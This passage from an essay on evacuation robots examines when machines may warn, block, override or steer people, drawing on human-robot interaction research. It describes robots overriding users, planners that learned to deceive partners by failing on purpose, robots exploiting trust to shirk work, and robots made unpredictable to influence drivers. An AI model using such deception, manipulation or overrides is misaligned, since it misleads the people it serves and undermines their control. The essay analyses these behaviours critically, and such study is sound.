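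Perversely, the formula also makes blocking easier to justify when the warning is worse. If we use the failure rates from the Sudoku experiment (80% after a bare warning, 20% after a reason) and leave the other share at 50%, blocking is the better choice above 38% reliability after a bare warning, but only above 71% after a reason. Failure rates from a puzzle game shouldn't be used to program a fire robot, but a designer could clearly make blocking look necessary by writing poor warnings. Under a principle of Dworkin's, society must achieve an end without restricting liberty if it can, even at great expense or inconvenience, so the designer has to improve the warning first.

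The two harms are seldom equal. If the south exit is open, a visitor wrongly kept from the north exit may lose only a minute. If that is a tenth as bad as entering the fire, blocking is the better choice whenever the robot is right more than half the time. But if smoke has filled the southern stairs, blocking the north exit may kill her. So a robot that blocks one exit needs to be sure about both.

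The sum also gives no weight to coercion itself. Dworkin wanted a high standard of proof for paternalistic laws: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." If we take the ratio literally and count each person wrongly kept from a safe exit twice, the harm that blocking causes at 95% reliability rises from 0.025 to 0.05. That is slightly more than the 0.0475 it prevents, so warning becomes the better choice. Dworkin wasn't writing about fires and didn't mean the ratio as a measurement, but the calculation shows that even a modest weight for liberty can reverse the result.

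Finally, the 5% who ignore a correct warning do so for different reasons. Suppose three in five haven't taken the warning in and the other two are going back for somebody. If blocking helps only the first group, the harm it prevents at 95% reliability falls to 0.0285, barely more than the 0.025 it causes. This doesn't include any harm to the people the second group was going back for.

### Dogs and machines that disobey

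Guide dogs have long refused commands that would endanger their handlers. If a handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays still. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Reuth Mirsky (2025) argues that designers should build the same ability into artificial teammates.

She uses a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. In the fire scene, the robot would start from a standing goal, such as keeping people safe. It would then work out what the visitor currently wants and how she plans to get it, and check whether her plan fits her goal and its own. If it found a conflict, it would mediate by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding her. A robot that carried out the second step properly would find out about the colleague before it blocked the door.

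*R-HTN* (2026) describes planning agents that work similarly. When a command would break one of their safety directives, they change the plan but still try to achieve what the user intended. Such a robot might block the visitor and send a firefighter to her colleague's room instead.

A robot that blocks a person is harder to justify than a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into the road, though. The handler chose to work with the dog and can let go of the harness, while the robot stops someone who never asked for its help. Mirsky wants human designers to retain "ultimate control", but that doesn't help a visitor who is standing in front of the robot and wants it to move.

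One of Mirsky's examples shows how easily disobedience can go too far. She says the user still decides whether to accept a correction at the lowest level of autonomy. But her example for that level is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A lawyer could then sign a contract containing words she had rejected, and if she had meant the odd phrasing, the software would have changed the terms of the deal.

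Hornig and Mirsky (2026) analyse the problem mathematically in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. A leader proposes an action to a follower. If the follower obeys, the action happens; if it disobeys, nothing changes. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal, but only the follower can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones that merely continue the game. The follower gains a point for vetoing a harmful action and loses one for vetoing a harmless one.

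They prove that if a safe way to the goal exists and both sides play optimally, the leader reaches the goal. The follower doesn't need a reward for reaching the goal, which would make such a robot simpler to design. But the game also contains "safety traps", situations from which the leader can no longer reach the goal and the follower can veto harmful actions forever. The follower earns a point for each veto, so it can score extremely well even though the leader can't reach the goal.

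The proof depends on assumptions that fail in the burning building. In the game, an action that the leader recognises as reaching the goal is never harmful, but the exit the visitor recognises lies beyond the fire. A veto in the game also leaves everything unchanged, whereas smoke spreads while the visitor stands at the blocked door. The game also assumes that the follower never mistakes a safe action for a harmful one. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real environments change and that a faulty follower could allow harm. In a fire, a robot therefore shouldn't block one way out unless it can show the person another.

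### When should a robot obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from the orders and acts on its best estimate. People make mistakes, so the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the second robot can improve on obedience in the long run, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

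This result assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left something out disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations erred towards obedience and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

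Suppose the visitor tells the robot to let her through to her colleague's room before she leaves by the safe exit. A robot that considers only fire and distance can explain the longer walk only by assuming that she enjoys walking. If its designer has ruled that out, no preferences it can attribute to her make the order a good one. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind will never follow such an order, however often she repeats it.

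They also propose a check in which the robot obeys a person's first ten orders, for example, and records how often it would have chosen the same action if it had inferred her preferences from each order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Ten orders are far too many in a fire, so an operator could run the check during drills, though a drill won't reveal what people would risk for a colleague.

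Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. For a robot in a doorway, that means moving aside when someone who has understood the warning asks it to. Their argument is weaker when a mistake is fatal, because most of their analysis treats each order as independent of earlier ones, and a death prevents any later orders. But it is strongest when the robot knows least about what the person wants, as when it met the visitor thirty seconds ago.

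### Brakes, speed limits and invisible help

Many cars can already overrule their drivers. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted enough. Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the limit and, depending on the design, warns the driver, pushes back against the accelerator or reduces the power. The European Union requires both systems in new cars, but drivers must be able to override them. A driver can exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator as usual, or switch speed assistance off until the next time she starts the car.

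Emergency braking closely resembles Mill's bridge. A crash is nearly certain, there is almost no time for a warning, and hardly any driver wants to crash. The interference lasts seconds and often protects a pedestrian as well as the driver. But a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind.

Speeding is dangerous but not certain to cause harm, and there is plenty of time to warn the driver, so a gentler device makes sense. The main reason to let the driver override it is that the car may lack relevant information. Its map may be out of date, or the driver may be taking his pregnant wife to the maternity ward, which is one of Feinberg's examples of a reasonable risk. Mill's idea of liberty adds little to the case for an override, because speeding endangers other people.

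Drivers notice when their car brakes for them, but people may not notice a machine's corrections under some kinds of shared control, in which a person and a machine steer together. When Tabrez and colleagues introduced RARE in 2019, they contrasted it with an earlier system that assumed people misunderstood how a machine would respond to their inputs and used shared control to "invisibly correct" the difference.

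Some invisible corrections are harmless. Milli and colleagues mention software that hides cursor jitter on a slow network by displaying the path the user probably intended, which helps her do what she was already trying to do. Mirsky describes a wheelchair that blends the user's instructions with known goals such as safe navigation. Few users would complain if it smoothed out a tremor or kept the wheels off a kerb, though some would like to know it was doing so.

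But suppose the visitor uses such a wheelchair and steers towards the north corridor, and the chair gradually curves south. She may think that she misjudged the turn. The chair has then blocked her choice and also given her a false belief about who turned it, so the correction must be defended against objections to deception as well as to force. She can't override a correction she hasn't noticed. She also learns nothing about the fire, and if she changes to an ordinary wheelchair outside the southern stairs, she may head straight back. A joystick that stiffened, with a spoken "Fire ahead", would turn her just as well and let her know that the chair had intervened and why.

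### A door that opens after ten seconds

A robot could block a person for a limited time and explain why. It might stand in the doorway and say, "There is a fire at the north end. The south exit is clear. I'll move in ten seconds if you still want to go." This is roughly what Feinberg would allow the officer at the bridge to do, and a very short version of Dworkin's waiting period.

In the earlier example, three of every five people who ignored a correct warning hadn't taken it in. If ten seconds is enough for them to understand it, a ten-second block protects them as well as a permanent one would. The other two, who are going back for somebody, lose ten seconds, and so do people who can see that the robot is wrong. Ten seconds may be too long for the father, so the robot should move at once for anyone who shows that they know about the fire.

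None of the three features is enough without the others. If the robot gives no reason, the visitor knows only that it is in her way, and she may spend the ten seconds getting angry with it. If the reason is false, she will use her override badly. An override is useless to someone who doesn't know about it or can't operate it, and a time limit doesn't help much if the robot breaks down in the doorway. Wagner notes that evacuation robots make clutter more dangerous if they get stuck in it, so a robot that may block doors should be light enough for one person to push aside when its power fails.

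Even a ten-second stop would be wrong if thirty people were pressing from behind, because it could cause a crush. The robot should then stay out of the doorway and only warn them. A small child can't weigh the warning, so the robot could reasonably keep the door shut until an adult arrived, provided that it could recognise a child and the hall was safe to wait in. If opening the door would let smoke into a crowded stairwell, the robot may refuse to move, because the visitor can't accept that risk on behalf of the people on the stairs. It must still tell her why, show her another way out and, if her colleague is behind the door, call the firefighters with his room number.

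## What changes when a robot learns by itself how to influence people?

In the cases so far, people wrote the robot's phrases or decided when it could block a door. But a robot can work out its own ways of changing what people do if its designers give it a reward for the team's result and a model of how people react. For each possible action, the robot predicts what the person will do next and how well the team will score, then picks the action with the highest predicted score. If the team would score higher when the person believed something different, this method favors actions that produce that belief, whether or not it is true.

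### A robot that drops bottles on purpose

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm and a human partner clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The team got 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if the robot broke the glass. The score didn't change if the robot dropped a bottle or the person stepped in.

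The robot can't observe how much the person trusts it, so its planner treats trust as a hidden variable from 1 to 7 and estimates it from whether they step in. Chen and colleagues built the model from the choices and trust ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the robot. In the model, trust rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails, and it falls further if it was high before. People with less trust in the robot step in more often, especially to save the glass.

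A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. A robot that took trust into account started with the bottles and left the glass until last. People stepped in for the glass 31% less often in an online test with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a test with a real robot and 20 participants. The robot never failed in these tests, so the trust people developed in it was justified.

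Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. They also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The planner had the robot reach for the can first. If the simulated person let it, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately failed with all three bottles before reaching for the glass. By then she was likely to step in. Failing with the bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it raises the team's expected score if it makes her more than about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass herself.

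The person ends up with a more accurate belief about the glass, but only because the robot has given her a false one about the bottles. The arm couldn't speak. If its designer had included the sentence "I will probably break the glass" among its actions, and people believed it, the robot would not have needed to deceive anyone. So designers can prevent some learned deception by giving the robot an honest alternative that works at least as well.

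Rewarding the robot for being trusted would not solve the problem. In the same simulations, a planner that maximised trust had the robot reach for the glass first, partly because people who didn't yet trust it would take the glass away and never see it fail. *ToP-ToM*, a 2023 paper on trust-aware robots, describes another planner, whose model assumed that people who distrust a robot do the opposite of what it advises. This gives the robot a reason to recommend the wrong exit to them. The paper reports that such planning led to manipulative behaviour that harmed the long-term relationship.

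### Taking advantage of trust

Chen and colleagues' robot shared its partner's goal, but Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, examined robots whose goals may differ from the person's. In their main example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they can't carry plates at the same time. Both get a point for every plate on the table at the end, and both lose points for their own effort. The person doesn't know how many points the robot loses for carrying plates.

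| | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts as if she knew its goal | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot takes advantage of her trust | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the robot brings only one plate, she concludes that carrying more would be hard for it, and she helps. The robot gains 0.4 points, she loses 2, and the table is one plate short. If she had known that carrying plates is rarely hard for robots like this one, and had suspected that it might mislead her, the trick would have failed and the robot would have brought all four.

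A robot's influence doesn't always leave the person worse off. In a simulation of two partners pushing a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way so that the person would take over, and both did better as a result. Losey and Sadigh also had 10 people balance a pole on a moving cart with a robot's help. They wrote the robot's strategy by hand, based on the idea behind their model. When the robot tipped the pole at the start, people worked harder, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 out of 7, although this was one of its goals. They still felt they understood the robot about as well as before.

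Losey and Sadigh suggest using such behaviour in rehabilitation, where patients may let a machine do too much of the work. That is a good reason to make patients work harder, but a physiotherapist would normally tell the patient what she was doing, and a robot could too.

### Learning from recordings

A robot doesn't need an explicit model of trust to learn how to influence people. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of people playing a cooking game in pairs. With offline reinforcement learning, a robot can learn from recorded behaviour which actions lead to reward, without trying anything out on people.

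In one task, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The program learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner, who in one game dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody had done this in the recordings, but the program had combined games in which people put plates down with games in which people picked up a nearby plate. In another task, tomato soup earned double, and the program learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes.

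Ten people played with the programs, and scores were higher than with programs that copied human players. Hong and colleagues also paired the programs for the tomato task with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The advantage largely disappeared, which is good evidence that the programs had gained it by changing what people did.

A designer can program a robot in a doorway to move after ten seconds and give a true reason. The cooking program learned to keep its partner from the onions, but nobody decided for how long, and it had no way to tell its partner that tomato soup was worth more. Hong and colleagues warn that a program with the wrong objective, or an inaccurate model of the situation, can make people perform worse.

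### Influence that wears off

People also learn, so their responses to a robot can change over repeated encounters. In Sagheb, Mun and colleagues' *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), 45 people online and 10 at a driving simulator met an autonomous car 36 times. The car earned points for slowing them down, for example by moving into their lane. Its planner was designed as if people would always respond in the same way, but drivers who often gave way at first passed the car more often by the end.

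As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues made the robot harder to predict by giving it a bonus for keeping people unsure whether it cared about avoiding collisions. The bonus depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 belief and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 belief. In a test with 11 people, a drone with this bonus sometimes gave way early and sometimes late. Over 25 crossings with each drone, it spent less time backing away from people than a predictable drone did.

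Later work confirms that this influence can last, and that people notice. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, a car that planned for drivers' adaptation kept its influence over 20 people through 60 encounters, but they found it harder to predict than the alternatives. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove alongside three versions of a merging car: a transparent one, an unpredictable one, and an adaptive one that became unpredictable when its merges started to fail or when drivers seemed to expect it to yield.

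| Median rating out of 7 | Transparent | Adaptive | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The adaptive car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one, but drivers trusted it much less than the transparent one. Mun and colleagues also conclude that influence depends on unpredictability, not on whether the car seems assertive. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from simulated drivers they programmed to be cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive when sure. They did not test real drivers with a car that merged firmly every time.

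An unpredictable evacuation robot would be useless, because the visitor has to know that its arm points to an exit. Robot cars compete with human drivers for space, but the evacuation robot is meant to get the visitor out alive, which is also what she wants. True warnings also don't have to lose their effect, since someone who has found the robot right about one fire has more reason to listen at the next alarm.

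### Steering people to find out what they want

A robot might also steer a person to find out what her goal is. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. For every pair of possible goals, the robot compares how likely each next action is under the two goals and adds up the differences. It then tries to bring the person to a point where the total is large, while still doing the task.

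Suppose the visitor is either leaving or looking for her colleague. In the main hall she would walk straight ahead in both cases, so the robot would learn nothing about her goal. At a junction, 90% of people leaving would turn left, but only 10% of people looking for a colleague would. If the robot initially considered both goals equally likely, seeing her turn left would make it 90% sure she was leaving. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods Ghose and colleagues compared it with.

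The method could account for the colleague whom RARE leaves out, but only if the designer had listed him as a possible goal. Ghose and colleagues point out that questions can be a burden and that speech isn't always possible. In a fire, though, asking "Are you looking for someone?" takes two seconds, and the robot should not send a person to a junction just to see which way she turns.

### Whose preferences count afterwards?

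A robot that works beside someone every day may change what she wants. Franklin and Ashton explain that robots learn people's preferences by watching or asking them. Neither method shows whether the robot caused the preference it recorded.

Suppose a warehouse worker likes planning her own rounds. By her present preferences, a day of planning them is worth 5 points and a day of following a robot's plan is worth 2. After five days of following the robot, she stops enjoying planning, and each further day of following is worth 8 points to her. The robot can let her plan her own rounds for 20 days or lead her for all 20.

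| Preferences that count | Leave her alone | Lead her |
|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 100 | 40 |
| Those she has each day | 100 | 130 |
| Those she ends up with | 100 | 160 |

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, compare eight rules of this kind and find faults in all of them. Counting a person's final preferences lets the robot shape the preferences by which it will be judged. Counting the initial ones can hold people to views they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot, for example, might go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought because the patient endorsed them at the start. Relying on initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing poetry after he has come to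 hate it.

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious alternative, in which the robot may act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The worker's robot would have to leave her alone, because 40 is less than 100. They admit that in many settings this rule would prevent the robot from acting.

### Influence through wording

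A robot can also shift people's values without being rewarded for it. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, give the example of someone who tells a robot to "break her phone" when the robot knows two women with phones. Dialogue software usually clears up ambiguity before any moral check, so the robot asks whether to break Shauna's phone or Leah's. By asking, it implies that it is willing to break one, even if it would later refuse.

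In Jackson and Williams's experiments, people who read or watched such exchanges considered the act more permissible afterwards than before. The experiments didn't include a human who asked the same question, so we can't tell whether a robot's question has more effect than a person's. The effect still matters for safety. If a manager tells a robot to lock the fire door and it asks "The north one or the south one?", staff who overhear may conclude that locking fire doors is acceptable. Designers can avoid this by having the robot check whether a request is acceptable before asking about its details.

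Language models let robots say things that no designer has read in advance. The most relevant evidence on how persuasive these models are comes from the game by Moore and colleagues, in which o3 persuaded human players more often than human persuaders did. Current models may well be more persuasive than o3, but the game involved no robot and no danger. For robots that speak through such models, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) offers an experimental framework, and *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) offers a theoretical model. Neither the framework nor the model can replace testing these robots in a smoky building.

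Several robots together may be more persuasive than one. Franklin and Ashton cite an experiment in which people changed their first answers to match those of a group of robots. If five robots in a building all point south, they may be relying on the same sensor, but a visitor could easily take them for five separate opinions.

### Can designers limit what a robot learns to do?

One proposal is to make the robot plan less far ahead. Leading the warehouse worker loses 15 points in the first five days and gains 3 points a day after that, so a robot that plans for ten days or fewer gains nothing by changing her. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can also encourage bad influence. A news feed that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even if its users later stop trusting it. A robot that plans for one fire at a time likewise ignores how its influence affects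 later fires.

Designers could also forbid influence unless the person would approve of it under all of her possible preferences, as in Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule. But their model counts beliefs as part of a person's state of mind. The visitor who hasn't heard about the fire thinks the short route is better. Judged by that belief, a warning makes her worse off, so the rule could forbid it. A designer would have to let the robot correct factual mistakes freely and apply the rule only to changes in what people want.

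Deception needs a different remedy, which is to subtract points when a person's beliefs become less accurate. Suppose the person clearing the table thinks the robot will succeed with a bottle 95% of the time and with the glass 80% of the time, when the true figures are 100% and 10%. Her errors total 75 percentage points. After the deliberate failures, she believes the figures are 40% and 30%, and her errors total 80. The penalty would narrowly discourage the trick. But if the designer gave more weight to the glass, because breaking it costs more, the trick would count as an improvement. It is safer to penalise every belief that becomes less accurate, without letting improvements in other beliefs offset the penalty.

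Even then, the robot has to estimate what people believe and judge those beliefs against its own information. If its sensors wrongly report a fire, it will treat a visitor who correctly believes that the corridor is clear as mistaken. The penalty also doesn't address the worker's lost taste for planning, which is neither true nor false, or a plate left beside a cook.

Testing might catch some of these effects. Researchers can remove the robot and see whether people behave differently, or pair it with a partner that can't be influenced, as Hong and colleagues did. They can also ask people what they think the robot is trying to do. In the pole-balancing experiment, people's answers to this question revealed a false belief that didn't show up when researchers asked whether they understood the robot.

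According to *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), the actions that influence people are still hard to identify because the interactions are so complex. A test for influence measures how large an effect is, but someone still has to judge whether the influence is acceptable, since a truthful fire warning should also have a large effect. A short test may miss changes that take weeks, or find an effect that soon wears off. If the robot keeps learning after the test, it may find a new way to influence people. Designers can stop it from learning until they have tested the next version, but it will then adapt more slowly to its teammate.

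Hong and colleagues want programs to be properly uncertain about what people value. Such uncertainty should make a robot more careful about pushing people towards a goal they may not have, but it also gives the robot a reason to steer them into choices that reveal what they value, as Ghose and colleagues' planner does. A designer who adds the uncertainty should therefore also let the robot ask questions.

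A cruder safeguard is to limit what the robot can do. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot could drop bottles on purpose only because they had added deliberate failure to its list of actions, and a designer can leave that action out. But the cooking program blocked its partner with the same movements it used to fetch ingredients, and a robot that works in a kitchen can't do without them.

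## Can people agree to be steered, and what must they be told?

Consent can make a wrong harmless. In a phrase that Berzuk and colleagues quote, it "transforms the brawl into the boxing match". A robot's lie or a blocked door might also be harmless if the person affected had agreed to it. But the visitor in the burning building has less than a minute and hasn't yet agreed to anything.

### Before, during and after the fire

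Consent given in the moment is valid if the visitor understands what the robot proposes and is free to refuse. If the robot asks "Shall I lead you to the south exit?" and she says yes, she has agreed to follow it, but not to anything she doesn't know about, such as being told something false about the north exit. Her consent also means little if the robot has just frightened her with an exaggeration, or would have blocked her way if she had refused. Nobody needs permission to tell someone about a fire, though, so the robot shouldn't use its one sentence to ask for it.

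Someone who joins the building's fire team can agree to much more, because there is time to explain. The operator can demonstrate what the robot will do, say how often it has been wrong and show people how to stop it. The agreement should lapse when new software gives the robot new ways of influencing people. The agreement is also doubtful if employees would lose their jobs by refusing. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "take it or leave it" contracts, which parents may sign because they think their child needs the robot.

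Advance consent is most useful to people who expect to judge badly later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse any later request for junk food, then asks it to forget that and order some. They leave open what the assistant should do. Suppose a team member agrees that the robot may keep her from going back into a smoky corridor, then demands to pass during a fire. If the smoke has confused her, her earlier decision should count, because she made it for this situation. If she has heard a child behind the door, she has a reason that she didn't consider when she agreed. The agreement could require the robot to let her through when she says that somebody is inside.

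The robot can only presume a bystander's consent. Doctors do this when an unconscious patient would suffer from a delay and would almost certainly agree to treatment. The visitor is awake, so the presumption ends as soon as she answers. Until then, it might cover a loud warning or a brief stop while she listens. It doesn't cover a lie when the truth would work, since hardly anyone would choose to be deceived for no benefit. Even if 95 out of 100 visitors would accept a lie as a last resort, the other five have not agreed to it.

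A visitor's approval afterwards is not permission, but it can show whether the robot correctly presumed her consent. She has to know what the robot did, because if she still believes its lie, her thanks don't show that she approves of being lied to. Operators also hear only from survivors. If a robot lies to 100 people, and 90 escape while 10 follow its directions into smoke and die, a survey of the 90 could find unanimous approval.

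### Does knowledge help?

In "Knowledge Isn't Power", Berzuk and colleagues argue that people may be unable to give informed consent to social robots, which use lifelike behaviour such as smiles to communicate. To give informed consent, a person must understand the information they are given. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal", for example, may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

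Social robots make it harder for people to understand what they are agreeing to, because the robots' appearance doesn't match their abilities. A robot can close its eyes and keep watching through a camera somewhere else. A sales robot could chat pleasantly while it analyses a customer's face and searches everything she has posted publicly. The law offers limited help because courts strongly presume that people who deal face to face know whom they are dealing with.

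Explaining the robot may not solve the problem, because people's responses to it are partly instinctive. People see intentions in moving shapes, and even a moving stick. They may defer to a robot because they think computers are unbiased and because refusing feels rude. In an experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, people knew they could abandon a tedious task at any time, but nearly half obeyed a robot that told them to continue. On this view, a person who can't resist the robot hasn't really made a decision, even if she is well informed.

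The argument combines two problems, false belief and pressure, that need different remedies. Berzuk and colleagues accept that people don't simply mistake robots for living things. If someone knows that a robot's smile is mechanical and still finds it hard to say no, she has no false belief to correct, but she does need an easy way to refuse.

The obedience experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because more than half of the participants stopped before the end. In a 2013 version from the same laboratory, 46% obeyed the robot to the end, compared with 86% who obeyed a human experimenter. If obeying the robot shows that people can't consent to dealing with robots, the higher rate of obedience to a human casts even more doubt on consent between people.

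An evacuation robot with lights and pointing arms has few social features, and people don't become attached to it in thirty seconds. The greater danger is that they will defer to it because it is a computer. Berzuk and colleagues disagree with the philosopher John Danaher, who considers a robot's lies about the outside world no worse than a person's. They argue that people may believe a robot more readily because they assume it has better information. The visitor could easily assume this about a robot connected to the building's sensors.

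Berzuk and colleagues want designers to keep misleading features away from anything that matters to a person's decision, and to protect her choice about whether to deal with the robot at all. They don't conclude that designers should abandon social robots. The visitor could die if she thinks the robot can see the southern stairs when it has no sensor there, but it does little harm if she thinks the robot is worried about her.

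Their comparison with bars is perhaps more useful. Canadian law requires businesses that sell alcohol to take steps to protect their customers, because the businesses profit from a product that weakens people's judgement. By the same reasoning, an operator has a heavier duty when people's consent is weaker. A notice at reception wouldn't excuse an operator who knew that the robot's map was out of date.

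### Agreeing to be deceived

People can agree to be deceived without knowing when. Poker players do, and so do staff whose employer warns them to expect fake phishing emails. In research, "authorized deception" means that participants learn beforehand that the study will mislead them, but not how. US federal rules exempt some brief, harmless behavioural experiments from most requirements, but deceptive ones only if participants have authorised the deception in this way.

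These agreements work because they have limits. A poker player knows what the others may lie about and when the game ends, and she can decide how much to bet. If the visitor gave a robot general permission to lie "when necessary", she would know none of this, and her life could depend on the lie.

A more specific agreement can remove most of the deception for people who know about it, but it leaves them with less information than the truth would. Suppose the fire team agrees that the robot may say "The north exit does not open" whenever it wants people to stay away. Over ten alarms, the robot says this six times because the door is jammed and four times because the corridor is on fire. Team members who know the practice take the sentence to mean only "Don't go north", so it no longer deceives them. But if smoke fills the southern stairs and they have to go north, they won't know whether to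 bring a crowbar or a fire extinguisher. The visitor, who never heard about the agreement, still believes that the door is jammed, so the team's consent does not reduce the deception for her.

### Better off, as judged by whom?

An operator could ask only whether people benefit, not whether they consent. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so that officials don't impose their own idea of a good life. This standard works well for the visitor who hasn't heard about the fire, because she wants to live both before and after the robot speaks. It also explains what is wrong with saving the father who went back for his daughter, if he would rather have taken the risk.

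The standard is less helpful when the influence changes the values a person uses to judge it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem in *"As Judged By Themselves"* (2019). A nudge may lead someone into an experience that changes her values, and she may then approve of it only because her values changed, as Bob did after his conversion to conspiracy theories. In response, Richard Pettigrew's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2023) proposes combining the values a person holds at different times, giving each set a weight.

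Following the robot was worth 40 points under the warehouse worker's original preferences and 160 under her final ones. Planning her own rounds was worth 100 under both. With equal weights, leading her is worth (40 + 160) / 2 = 100 points, so the two options tie. But if the robot could make her like following its plans even more, raising the 160 to 200, the average would rise to 120. Weighting therefore reduces the reward for changing her preferences but doesn't remove it. It also assumes that her scores at different times are on the same scale.

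We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence that seems sinister in one story can seem desirable in another with the same mathematical structure. If the worker were a patient who gradually came to enjoy exercise, most people would be pleased for her. Before the worker starts, the robot's operator should tell her that following the robot's plans may change what she enjoys, and ask whether she minds.

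### Could the designer announce it?

A method passes the publicity test if its designer could announce it beforehand and still use it. Thaler and Sunstein, who adapt the test from John Rawls, use it to exclude policies that a government would be unwilling to defend in public. Many people seem to apply a similar test, since their support for misleading a teammate fell when they thought the teammate would find out.

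The designer has to tell people about the practice, but not about each use of it. An employer can tell staff that it holds surprise fire drills without giving the dates. A notice at reception could read, "In a fire, our robots light the safe route. They may stand in a doorway for up to ten seconds to warn you." Both methods would work at least as well after people had read it. But an operator could not expect people to believe its robots after posting a notice that read, "Our robots may tell you that a working exit is locked." Overstatement falls in between. People who knew that "the corridor is on fire" might mean that only part of it was burning would still avoid the corridor, but someone trapped there would know to look for a way through.

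The test detects deception well but often misses coercion, so a method that passes may still use too much force. For example, a threat to cancel the visitor's access to the building works better if everyone has heard of it, and a permanently locked door works whether or not people know about it.

Experiments mostly suggest that a nudge still works when people are told about it, although designers sometimes worry that it won't. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete forms about the medical care they would want at the end of life, with some choices already selected. The preselected choices still influenced people who knew about them. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave people €10 and invited them to spend some of it on climate protection. A default of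 €8 increased contributions, and disclosing its likely influence, its purpose or both made no clear difference. In *Nudging Healthy Food Choices* (2016), Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder placed healthy snacks beside the till in railway station shops. Sales of those snacks rose, with or without a sign explaining the arrangement.

None of these experiments involved a robot or an emergency. It is also unclear why the disclosed nudges worked. People may have gone along because they agreed with the aim, or because knowing about a nudge didn't help them resist it, as Berzuk and colleagues would expect. Researchers could test this by asking people about their own aims before nudging them. If a disclosed nudge moved people who rejected its aim as much as people who shared it, the disclosure, though honest, would not have given anyone more control.

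### What to say in five seconds

An operator can disclose that the robot steers people, what it aims at, how it does so, how certain it is and who set its goal. In thirty seconds, a robot speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say 75 words if the visitor stood still and listened. It would be better to say about a dozen words and let her walk.

| What people could know | During the fire | In training or on a sign |
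|---|---|---|
| That the robot steers people | A label and flashing lights | "Robots guide people out of this building." |
| Its aim | "I'm helping people get out." | What it does if someone wants to go back for a colleague |
| Its method | "I'll move in ten seconds." | Everything it may do, with a demonstration |
| Its uncertainty | "The sensor detected fire a minute ago." | How often its warnings have been wrong |
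| Who set its goal | The operator's name on its side | Who chose the trade-offs, and how to complain |

The robot has to give the age of a sensor reading on the spot, because that age changes from minute to minute. The sentence in the table takes about three seconds to say and could make the visitor look before she opens a door. A general error rate is of little use to her during an escape, but a fire team should know it before agreeing to work with the robot. Training should also cover the method, except for anything the visitor needs to know to use an override, which the robot should tell her on the spot.

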